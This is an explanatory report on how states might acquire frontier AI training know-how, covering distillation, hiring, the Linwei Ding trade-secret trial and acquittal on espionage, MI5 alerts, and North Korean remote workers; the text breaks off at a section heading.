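# State-directed acquisition of foreign AI algorithmic know-how

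## Algorithmic know-how and degrees of state involvement

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, called frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the United States, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and ByteDance. Each company has unpublished knowledge of how to design and train its models, which a government whose own developers lag has a reason to want. Such a government might recruit an insider, break into a company's network, hire researchers away, buy into a start-up, or query the models through ordinary customer accounts. Acquisition is state-directed only if a government body ordered or tasked someone to carry it out. Public debate tends to treat any transfer to a foreign firm as theft, and any theft by a foreign firm as the work of its government. Judging a particular case requires knowing what left the company and what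 part, if any, a government played.

### What a rival could take

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, testified to American senators in April 2026. Her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) divides the targets of acquisition into the finished model and the three inputs that go into it: algorithms, data and hardware.

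The finished model is a file of numbers called weights, probably several terabytes for a leading system. Anyone who copies the file can run and modify the model without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. But the file does not record how the developer arrived at those numbers, so it is of limited help in building a better successor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

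Algorithmic know-how is knowledge of how to build and train a model. It includes architectures (the design of the network), training recipes, data preparation, reinforcement-learning methods, training software and experience using them. Toner calls the privately held part "algorithmic secrets" and points out that such a secret may fit into one or a few sentences in an internal document or chat message. This makes it much easier to take than a file of several terabytes. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that these secrets allow a developer to train powerful models with fewer resources, and that companies probably guard them less well than model weights. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt to dangerous AI development.

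Training data is a separate target. It ranges from trillions of words of scraped text to carefully written examples and human ratings of model answers. In spring 2026, according to Toner, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a supplier to leading American laboratories. Model outputs are the easiest to get, since any customer receives them. A developer can train its own model on them, which is called distillation, but Toner stresses that distillation cannot copy a whole model. Hardware designs include plans for specialised chips and for the data centers that link thousands of them. Toner considers stolen chip designs of limited use without access to leading-edge factories, most of which belong to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

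These distinctions are not always clear in practice. Software that spreads a training run over thousands of chips counts as know-how, even if an employee copies it from the same folder as a chip design.

### One recipe as text, as code and as a person

How much a rival gains depends on the form in which the know-how arrives, and a recipe for reinforcement learning shows this well. In this stage of training, a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In early 2025 DeepSeek described the training of its reasoning model R1 in a public report. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model write a group of answers to each question and gives every answer an "advantage":

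A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the answer's score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its group. Better-than-average answers become more likely and worse ones less likely. A limit called a clip restricts how much the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) can change in one round.

A team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University then tried to get the same results. As Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, recount, their first run scored 30 points on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems in mathematics. DeepSeek had reached 47 from the same starting model. Other groups had similar trouble, which led the team to suspect that the R1 report left out critical details. They worked their way up in steps:

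| Change to the recipe | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain method | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit, instead of punishing them | 36 |
| Raise the upper clip | 38 |
| Add a gradual penalty for excessive length | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight, instead of every answer | 42 |
| Skip questions that the model gets all right or all wrong | 50 |

The final change follows from the formula. If every answer in a group has the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. The change to the clip is even smaller. The team raised the upper setting from the usual 0.2 to 0.28. At 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so unusual lines of reasoning barely become more likely and the model's answers soon become nearly identical. An employee could pass on the new setting in one sentence, which makes it the kind of secret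 Toner describes.

The original 17-point shortfall is not a clean measure of what DeepSeek withheld, because the ByteDance team used its own data and software, and the gain from each step may depend on the order of the steps. Still, it shows that a capable group with a written description can fall well short and then make up the difference on its own. A weaker group might not have done so. Economists call the ability to understand and use acquired knowledge "absorptive capacity".

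Code would give the rival more than a prose description, because it records every setting, including those that nobody thought worth mentioning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) provides an example. In reinforcement learning, some chips generate answers while others update the model, and the two groups compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. When the researchers calculated the model's last layer at higher numerical precision on both sides, the success rate that training was approaching rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The Chinese company MiniMax had already published this fix. If it had not, a rival with only a prose description of the recipe would have had little reason to look for a problem in the last layer's precision.

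The rival cannot tell from the code alone which of its many settings matter. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study that question, and found that methods that look better in small runs can turn out worse in large ones. A leaked table of such results might therefore be more valuable than the code, at least to a company with few chips for experiments.

The engineer who made the recipe work can also tell others what to do when a training run goes wrong. Yu and colleagues report that minor changes in data or settings can grow into large differences as training proceeds, and that well-reasoned improvements often fail. They monitor the length of the answers, the reward and the variety of the model's choices, and they warn that reward on the training problems often bears little relation to accuracy on new ones. Such skill is called tacit knowledge, which people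 gain from experience and documents do not fully convey.

Very little of this know-how reaches the public. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, reviewed 7,075 discussion threads in seven open-source training frameworks, the software packages that most practitioners use, and found 48 that reported a training failure. Pan also counted 1,598 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that proposed a general reinforcement-learning method for language models. Only 37 of those methods appeared in any of the frameworks. Some of the omitted methods may be excellent. But with so many candidates, an engineer who knows which few a leading laboratory relies on has valuable information for a new employer, even if all of those methods are public.

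### Why laboratories publish less

Much of this know-how used to appear in papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists at Google DeepMind, that the laboratory had made it harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to Fortune (2026), the new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to stop competitors from benefiting. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported on an industry-wide study that concluded AI companies are withholding key information.

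Researchers quoted in 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (roughly, "More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), explain the commercial reasoning by comparing AI with pharmaceuticals. A drug company can publish a finding and still rely on its patents, whereas an AI company tends to gain little from disclosure. As an example, they cite Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Google patented parts of the technology, but nobody pays Google for it.

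The same article describes a study by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his team of all 317 private AI companies that had reached a valuation above a billion dollars between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint. At OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, eight people had led five or more. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their work, so it somewhat understates how much they disclose. Because it is a total over many years, it also cannot by itself establish a decline.

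AI companies' secrecy now extends to outside evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites people familiar with talks in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators may publish, because they feared trade secrets would reach rivals. One idea discussed was to have employees watch the evaluators work. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, was free to share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

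Leading companies have retreated from publishing, but the field as a whole has not. By Pan's count, the number of papers proposing general reinforcement-learning methods rose from 72 a quarter in early 2025 to 386 in early 2026. Some of the most detailed published recipes are Chinese, including ByteDance's. But a smaller share of frontier practice is now public, so a competitor that once would have waited for the paper has to rediscover the method, hire someone who knows it, or take it.

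### Lawful and unlawful routes

Several of these options are legal. Anyone may read a paper, or download an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has released) and study its architecture. Studying the architecture usually leaves much of the recipe unknown, however. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the share of open-weight model downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from over 79 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. An investor may also buy a stake in a foreign start-up and learn about its technology as a shareholder, within the limits set by the contract and the host country's investment rules.

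Hiring is probably the most important lawful route for acquiring know-how, and it is routine among American firms. Fortune reported in August 2026 that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind over the previous year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Toner notes that people who change jobs often carry algorithmic secrets in their heads between companies and between countries. Departing engineers may take their general skills with them but clearly may not take copied files. A remembered but unpublished result falls between the two, and taking it leaves no trace on a server.

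Covert acquisition includes network intrusion, bribery and copying by insiders. Distilling a model against its provider's wishes is harder to classify. The three American companies that reported it consider it a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract. According to Toner, it could also count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means if it lets a competitor recreate training data.

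None of this establishes whether a state is involved, because a ministry can order a lawful recruitment drive and a thief can break into a network with no government role.

### Who asked, who paid and who received

An acquisition is state-directed if a government body ordered or tasked it. It is state-supported if a government funded, rewarded or assisted it, without proof of an order, and state-tolerated if a government knew of it and did not stop it. It is purely private if there is no sign of any of these. These categories are distinguished mainly by who asked for the material, who paid, and who received it. Three invented cases show how to apply them.

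Suppose that an intelligence officer, posing as a consultant, befriends an engineer at an American laboratory, asks for specific training recipes, pays for them and collects the files. This acquisition is state-directed in every respect. It would still be state-directed if the officer's agency gave the files to a private company, because the state requested them. The same is true if the engineer never realises that the consultant is an intelligence officer, though that ignorance could matter a great deal in court. US law defines economic espionage as stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent. A conviction therefore does not require proof that a government requested the theft.

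An engineer might copy training code, return home, found a company with it and win a municipal grant for returning scientists, all without anyone in government requesting the code. "State-supported" is the natural label, but it covers different situations. Officials may have promised the grant beforehand to anyone who brought back a foreign laboratory's methods, which would make it an inducement to steal, or they may have funded the company without knowing of the theft. The application's date and its description of the technology would help show which happened. A message from an official requesting that particular code before the engineer copied it would instead make the case state-directed.

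In the last case, a private company opens thousands of accounts under false names and collects the outputs of a foreign competitor's model, while officials at home do not intervene. The company had the idea, paid for the work and kept the results. The case counts as state-tolerated only if there is evidence that officials knew. A lack of prosecutions is weak evidence, since the authorities may not have noticed, may lack proof, or may see nothing illegal in breaking a foreign company's terms of service. A national plan that names AI as a priority is not a request for anybody's secrets either. Real cases of this type remain unresolved. In her April 2026 testimony, Toner asked whether Chinese companies were coordinating their distillation "with or without assistance from the government", and urged American agencies to find out.

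Quite often, public accounts don't even identify who took the know-how. Toner's example of stolen algorithmic secrets is a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal communication channels. She attributes it to "an attacker" and names no government, so on her account alone it fits none of the four categories.

### Kinds of evidence

Most of the public evidence concerns China and the United States, and most of it comes from American courts, agencies and companies, several of which have a stake in the conclusion. The kinds of evidence differ in which of the three facts they can establish, and some can establish none.

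| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Court records | What a particular person took, and sometimes for whom | They cover only people who were caught, and an indictment is an allegation until a court has tested it |
| Intelligence warnings | An agency's judgement about who gave the orders | Outsiders can rarely examine the basis for the judgement |
| Company access logs | Which accounts queried a model, how often and for what | The company chooses what to release, and an account does not reveal who commissioned its use |
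| Experiments | What a rival could gain from outputs under known conditions | They cannot show that any rival did so |
| Capability measurements | How far one country's models trail another's | A gap can narrow for many reasons besides theft |
| Historical studies | What past espionage gained for the states that used it | The technologies and institutions were different |
| Quantitative models | How much time or computing power stolen methods might save | The answer depends on assumptions that few data constrain |

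## What court cases have proved

Criminal trials give outsiders their closest look at how people take secrets from AI companies, because both sides can examine the files and question the witnesses. The best-known American case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential documents while arranging a second career in China. In January 2026 a jury found him guilty of trade-secret theft and economic espionage. In August the judge upheld the theft convictions but acquitted him of espionage. Prosecutors had proved what Ding took and that he meant to profit from it, but not that he meant to help a government.

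### Ding's files and his start-ups

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centers, where thousands of chips work together to train and run AI models. According to The Wire China, a news magazine that reconstructed the case from the trial evidence, he began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020. The recruiter had put him in touch with six companies by early 2022, but little came of it. He had more success in April 2022, when he was introduced to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi. Yuan was looking for a chief technology officer for the start-up, which was backed by the payments company Ant Group.

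Ding had a call with Yuan in May 2022, and on 21 May he uploaded his first batch of Google material. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how he copied text from internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those to a personal cloud account. He continued until 2 May 2023. The government counted 1,255 documents and some 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. It alleged that 105 of the documents were trade secrets.

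Rongshu offered Ding a job in June 2022 at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. That August, Yuan sent him a screenshot that mentioned Moma, Google's internal network, and asked him to tell Rongshu's software group about it. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. Ding still worked at Google at the time and had already uploaded hundreds of files. In The Wire China's account, the closest thing to a request for Google's information is this exchange with Yuan, a private businessman.

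In early 2023 the two men drew up a plan to buy Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. They pitched it to three large investment firms, but none invested. Sinovation Ventures replied that it needed more detail on implementation before it could judge whether the idea would work. Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April and started his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, which proposed to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a private start-up incubator in China, agreed to invest in Zhisuan in return for a 7 percent stake. In slides for MiraclePlus's investor day in Beijing in November 2023, Ding promised to "replicate and upgrade" the computing platform he had worked on at Google.

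Ding's contacts with state bodies began that autumn. He told MiraclePlus's founder that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan if the founder also took part. He met officials of a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing. His list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, and a think tank belonging to China's industry ministry. Around the start of December he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai's Xuhui district, one of many schemes that offer specialists incentives to bring their skills to China. In the application he promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

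The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. At trial, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone, but they alleged that a product video he shared with MiraclePlus showed technology Google had built. Access logs recorded a MiraclePlus executive watching it. The defence argued that Ding had kept the notes for his own use. "He never used them, he never transferred them," his lawyer Grant Fondo said in a closing argument quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jurors took about three hours to convict him on all 14 counts.

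### How much of it was algorithmic know-how

Prosecutors sorted the alleged secrets into seven categories. Four of them mainly concern hardware:

- detailed specifications for the main components of Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit or TPU
- the design and operation of complete TPU chips, machines and systems
- the design and operation of Google's machines built around GPUs, the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells
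- a chip component of the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines

The other three contain software design documents. One set describes the programs that divide work among TPUs, another does the same for GPUs, and the last covers networking on the SmartNIC.

The TPU and GPU software documents count as algorithmic know-how, and the networking documents arguably do too. None of the seven categories covers model architecture, data preparation or reinforcement learning recipes. A reader of these files would have learned a good deal about the machines Google uses to train Gemini, its main family of models, but little about how to train the models. The case is therefore weaker evidence about stolen training methods than the phrase "AI trade secrets" suggests.

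The files also varied in how useful they were likely to be to a Chinese start-up. Google makes TPUs for its own data centers and rents out access to them, so a company in Shanghai could not have bought any, and the plans alone would not have let it make its own. Documents on running large GPU clusters would probably have been more useful, since Ding and Yuan intended to buy Nvidia chips.

The two sides disagreed about how much the material would have helped Ding. Prosecutors said it let him "skip huge parts of the design process" and undercut a decade of work at Google. A defence expert, Steve Novak, found it very implausible that anyone could replicate the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. The defence also pointed out that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them. By convicting Ding, the jury accepted that Google had taken reasonable steps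 to keep the information secret, but it did not have to decide whether a competitor could have built anything with that information.

In a message after one interview, the recruiter passed on a Chinese company's worry that Google's infrastructure was mostly developed in-house and that its employees might not adapt well elsewhere. This is one employer's opinion, but it fits the idea that much of an engineer's skill is tied to a particular laboratory's tools. A rival that hires the engineer or reads their notes still has to rebuild those tools or adapt the engineer's methods to its own.

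### The elements of the two offences

American prosecutors can charge the same act of copying under two neighbouring sections of the federal criminal code, which differ in the state of mind they require.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Knowingly taking, copying, sending or receiving a trade secret without authorization | The same |
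| Who is to gain | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or its instrumentality or agent |
| Kind of gain | Economic | Any benefit, including a reputational, strategic or tactical one |
| State of mind about the gain | Intent | Intent or knowledge |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know of it | No such element |
| Proof that a government sponsored the theft | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
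| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

In 2025, Ding's lawyers tried to have the espionage charges dismissed, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. District Judge Vince Chhabria refused. He reasoned that the word "espionage" in the title of section 1831 doesn't make government sponsorship or coordination a requirement, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). The section also doesn't require the thief to have handed anything over.

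In these respects the offence is much broader than state-directed acquisition, but it is narrow in another, because the benefit has to go to the government. Chhabria warned prosecutors they would have to show more than a benefit to "China as a country" or to Ding's own finances. He already found it "dubious" that Ding meant to help the Chinese government rather than use an opportunity it provided to help himself. He let the charges go forward largely because of an internal Zhisuan memo about selling services to government bodies and public universities.

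### Why the espionage counts failed

Ding uploaded the 105 documents between May 2022 and April 2023, but the state-linked evidence came later. The meetings with state-owned companies, the list of state customers and the talent application all date from September to December 2023. A defendant must have the required intention at the time of the crime, and Chhabria told prosecutors in June 2026 that he found it very hard to infer what Ding wanted in April from what he did in September or October.

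Prosecutors had two answers. One was that Ding might have planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022, but Judge Chhabria saw too little evidence for this. The other was that in December 2023 Ding downloaded the same documents from his cloud account to his personal laptop. He had met the state-owned companies by then, so if the download was part of the crime, he would have had the intention when he acted. Chhabria objected that the theft was complete by April and that the government had never told the jury that the download was also a theft. Fondo agreed, adding that prosecutors "could have cured it with a few sentences" at the trial.

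On 29 June the judge upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding on the other seven counts, which were for economic espionage. He found that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give secrets to anyone in it. At most, he found, Ding wanted by late 2023 "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

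A better-argued case about the December download might not have succeeded either. It would have avoided the timing problem, but the government would still have had to persuade a jury that Ding, who was looking for customers, intended or knew that the theft would benefit the state that might buy from him. His clumsiness also counted in his favour on this point. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, a commentary for lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026) likewise wrote that a defendant's ineptitude, along with timing, can undermine proof of intent.

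The acquittal means that no reasonable jury could have found the element proved on this evidence. It does not mean that the Chinese government had no interest in Ding. But section 1831 requires much less than an order from a state, and prosecutors failed to meet even that lower standard, so the trial evidence falls far short of showing state direction. A private businessman asked Ding about Google's systems. The salary offer and the one signed investment came from private companies, and nobody proved that anyone received the files. On the public evidence, this was a private theft, and Ding sought state support afterward.

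### Sentence and appeal

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Miller put the fine at $2,500, but Business Today (2026) put it at $25,000.

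MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. Prosecutors can appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a guilty verdict. A successful appeal would restore the jury's verdict, but the standard is demanding, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. In October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding.

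### Private rivals and state-owned buyers

Google had lost secrets to an employee before, in a case that involved no foreign state. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in its self-driving car programme who became an executive at Uber, pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts of trade-secret theft. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison and more than $756,000 in restitution, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. His prison term was longer than Ding's, although the secrets went towards an American competitor. Chenguang Gong, who also pleaded guilty to a single count of theft, received 46 months for stealing missile-detection and tracking technology from a company in the Los Angeles area, the Department of Justice announced.

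Sentences depend on pleas, the estimated value of the secrets and the judge, so these three are weak evidence of how courts rank the harm. They do make it hard to treat a Chinese destination as a sign of state involvement. Engineers steal from their employers to get ahead, and a local company may gain as much from the theft as a Chinese one.

Prosecutors have had mixed results with the economic espionage charge, even where the alleged beneficiary belonged to the Chinese state. In 2018 they indicted Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned chipmaker. After a trial without a jury, a federal judge in California acquitted the company of economic espionage and conspiracy, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. Prosecutors did win a conviction in a case involving the state-owned Pangang Group and a process for making white pigment. Walter Liew, an engineer in California, was sentenced to 15 years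 in prison in 2014 for economic espionage. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how the Justice Department permanently dropped the case against Pangang itself in July 2026, after 15 years.

| Case | What the secrets concerned | Who was to benefit | What the courts found about a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Google's AI chips, machines and cluster software | Ding and his start-up Zhisuan | No proof that he intended or knew of a benefit to the Chinese government |
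| Levandowski | Google's self-driving cars | Levandowski and Uber | No state in the case |
| Fujian Jinhua | Semiconductor technology | A state-owned chipmaker | Acquittal, so no proven espionage despite the state's ownership |
| Liew and Pangang | A process for making white pigment | A state-owned industrial group | Liew convicted of economic espionage; charges against Pangang dropped |

Liew, who was convicted, had a state-owned buyer for the process he was accused of stealing. Ding's case has no such buyer, only a slide of prospective customers drawn up months after he took the files.

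Much of the recent criminal enforcement around AI concerns hardware. Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, according to The Next Web, and American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China. Smuggled chips give a developer more computing power but not the methods for using it.

### The China Initiative and the cost of false accusation

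Before the Ding prosecution, the Justice Department had often failed to prove suspected Chinese espionage. It launched its China Initiative in November 2018 to combat economic espionage and intellectual property theft. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022, after what The Wire China calls a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, and promised to pursue espionage by other means.

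Many of these academics were not accused of stealing anything. The American Institute of Physics reported that some of the cases rested solely on the alleged concealment of ties to Chinese institutions. Officials argued that such concealment was part of a systematic effort by the Chinese government to exploit American research, even where no theft had occurred. They treated the undisclosed ties of Anming Hu, a NASA-funded researcher, as a scheme to defraud the agency. An FBI agent admitted making false statements in the investigation, and the judge acquitted Hu after the trial. When investigating another scientist, Franklin Feng Tao, the FBI relied on false evidence that someone had given it.

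These outcomes show that investigators wrongly treated a link to a Chinese university or funding scheme as a sign of disloyalty, then looked for a charge that would fit. The same inference would be tempting at an AI laboratory, where many researchers were born or trained in China and many have former classmates at Chinese competitors. The outcomes cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because some defendants in the programme pleaded guilty, an acquittal can follow a real offence, and the academics who attracted attention may not be typical.

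The government made a different error in Ding's case. A jury and a sceptical judge both found that he did steal, and the government was wrong only about the beneficiary. Chhabria also doubted the government's motives. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reported his remark in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case over another country. But in June 2026 he rejected a claim that the prosecution had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

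### Thefts that never reach a courtroom

Google nearly missed Ding. Each day, its systems record about 3 trillion data points on employee activity, and the software that tracks uploads and downloads logs six million events. A member of its security team testified that Ding's copying and pasting had removed the identifiers the software used to recognise sensitive documents. Google also had a tool meant to raise an alarm when an employee's badge and network connection were in different places, but the company did not notice that an intern was scanning Ding's badge in California while Ding's laptop was in China.

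In early December 2023, an upload of 66 files drew attention, partly because some contained information about other employees. An investigator questioned Ding by video, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, and closed the case. Google discovered the earlier uploads only about three weeks later, after an outsider told the company about Ding's presentation in Beijing.

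A more careful thief would not have advertised on a stage, so the people who end up in court are probably the clumsier ones, and few of them are likely to have been trained by an intelligence service. The shortage of convictions for state-directed theft of AI secrets is therefore only weak evidence that such theft is uncommon, and it is no evidence that such theft is widespread. Any estimate of the hidden cases must come from outside the courts.

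Some thefts that a company detects never lead to charges. The company may prefer to settle privately, because at a trial the defence can argue in public about what the secrets were and how badly the company guarded them. The thief may already be abroad. The law firm Sidley says that it is often hardest to get a result in a criminal court, and lists civil suits and the economic tools of several government departments as alternatives. When prosecutors do bring charges, a plea bargain can end the inquiry early, as Levandowski's did, leaving 32 counts untried.

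Even a full trial leaves out some evidence. The FBI interviewed Ding on the morning of the search, and he said he had taken the notes only for his career. The jury did not hear the interview because the agents had not read him his rights and Chhabria ruled it inadmissible. Classified evidence is a harder problem. If an intelligence agency knows from an intercepted message that a ministry received stolen files, prosecutors may have to choose between exposing the source and giving up the espionage charge. If they give up the charge, the public sees only an ordinary theft case. Nothing on the public record suggests that prosecutors faced this choice with Ding.

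## Intelligence warnings and threat reports

Intelligence agencies know of some thefts that never reach a court. They can accuse a foreign government without proving the case to a judge, and they rarely publish their evidence. Security companies release more detail, mostly about intrusions on networks they protect, but they also sell protection against the hackers they describe. Both have warned that states seek AI know-how through hacking, insiders, talent programmes, research grants, investment and remote workers with false identities. The evidence of government involvement is strong for some of these routes, but no agency or company appears to have publicly identified a training method that a foreign state took from a frontier laboratory.

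### Insiders and talent programmes

In October 2023 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, said that suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain, some through LinkedIn. City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk* quoted him calling it a campaign on "a pretty epic scale". In June 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that Chinese spies were aggressively using online job platforms to recruit people with access to sensitive information. China's embassy in London called that warning "entirely fabricated", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026).

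McCallum's figure is a count of approaches. An intelligence officer can send a LinkedIn message in a minute, and most recipients presumably ignore it. The figure also covers every kind of sensitive work, so it doesn't show how many AI engineers were approached or how many of them replied.

Linwei Ding is still the best-documented insider at an AI company, but prosecutors could not prove that he meant to help a government. Evidence that a government directed the spying is clearer in some military cases. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, reports that an operative working for China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) recruited an Oregon resident in 2021 and that the recruit later photographed a naval base in Washington state.

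National, provincial and city bodies in China run talent programmes that offer money and research facilities. The programmes are public, and applying to one is usually legal. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, dates from 2008. American objections mainly concern secrecy. In 2019 a US Senate subcommittee reported that some contracts forbade members to disclose the arrangement and gave the Chinese institution rights to their research.

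Ding is again the best AI example, but he applied to his programme only after he had copied the files. Still, a standing offer of money could tempt an engineer long before he applies. A government that runs such a programme may benefit from thefts without ordering them or knowing about them in advance.

### Research grants and investment

MI5's first independently published "Espionage Alert", issued on 30 September 2026, concerned the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). MI5 said the institute had "very strong ties" to the MSS, China's civilian intelligence service, and existed primarily to fund academic research that "directly improves MSS technical capability for espionage". More than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to projects funded by the institute, on subjects including AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding messages inside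 ordinary files or objects).

If MI5 is right, this is state-directed acquisition, because an intelligence service paid for research through an intermediary in order to use the results. China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), which reproduces a Guardian report, adds that MI5 believes it has clear evidence of sensitive information reaching Chinese intelligence. It also mentions that some of the academics received Chinese awards.

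It is much less clear what the MSS learned. Neither AsiaOne's report nor ABC News' *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026) names a project or a university, or gives the number of academics who worked on AI. The list of subjects suggests that the MSS wanted better tools for spying, and nothing in it points to the methods that frontier laboratories use to train their models. The Guardian's headline uses the word "stealing", which fits awkwardly because a sponsor normally gets to see the research it pays for. MI5's complaint is that the institute concealed its links to the MSS.

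MI5 accepted that many of the academics acted in good faith. Stan (2026), in *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*, notes that some may not even have known that CGTRI was funding their project. What they knew matters legally because Section 3 of Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to do something likely to materially assist a foreign intelligence service, if the person knows this or reasonably ought to. Section 17 covers accepting a material benefit from such a service. Now that MI5 has publicised the connection, an academic who continues the work will find it much harder to plead ignorance. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to university heads asking them to ensure that staff ended all arrangements with the institute. China's embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated".

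There is less public evidence on investment. In 2023 McCallum said that MI5 had seen more than 20 Chinese firms consider or attempt to gain access to sensitive British technology at companies or universities through investment, a count that may include deals nobody ever proposed. In one documented case close to AI, the British government used its investment-screening law in July 2022 to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensor technology to a company in Beijing. Ministers cited possible military uses but did not publicly accuse the company of acting for the Chinese state.

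### Remote workers under false identities

North Korea has the best-documented programme of placing people inside foreign technology companies. Its operatives apply for remote jobs with stolen or invented identities, and most of their pay goes to the government in Pyongyang. The American security company CrowdStrike (2026) calls the main group FAMOUS CHOLLIMA. The operatives use AI to make their personas more convincing and American front companies to appear local. In its 2026 global threat report, CrowdStrike estimated that the group's activity had more than doubled.

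The US Justice Department announced in June 2025 that North Korean workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies, with help from facilitators in the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan. One of the companies was a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. According to the department, a worker abroad gained access to its files, including technical data covered by American arms-export rules. This is probably the closest publicly known case to a foreign state obtaining an AI company's secrets through a fraudulent hire. The files concerned military equipment, and the department did not say that any of them contained methods for training frontier models.

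CrowdStrike considers money the group's main motive. According to TechInformed, the FBI warned in January 2025 that the North Korean workers also used their network access to copy proprietary and sensitive data. An operative who took the job for the salary can still read the company's code, and his superiors could ask for it at any time. Of all the reported routes, this one is the most clearly state-directed, but North Korea has no known frontier developer that could use what such a worker might find.

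### Intrusions at AI laboratories

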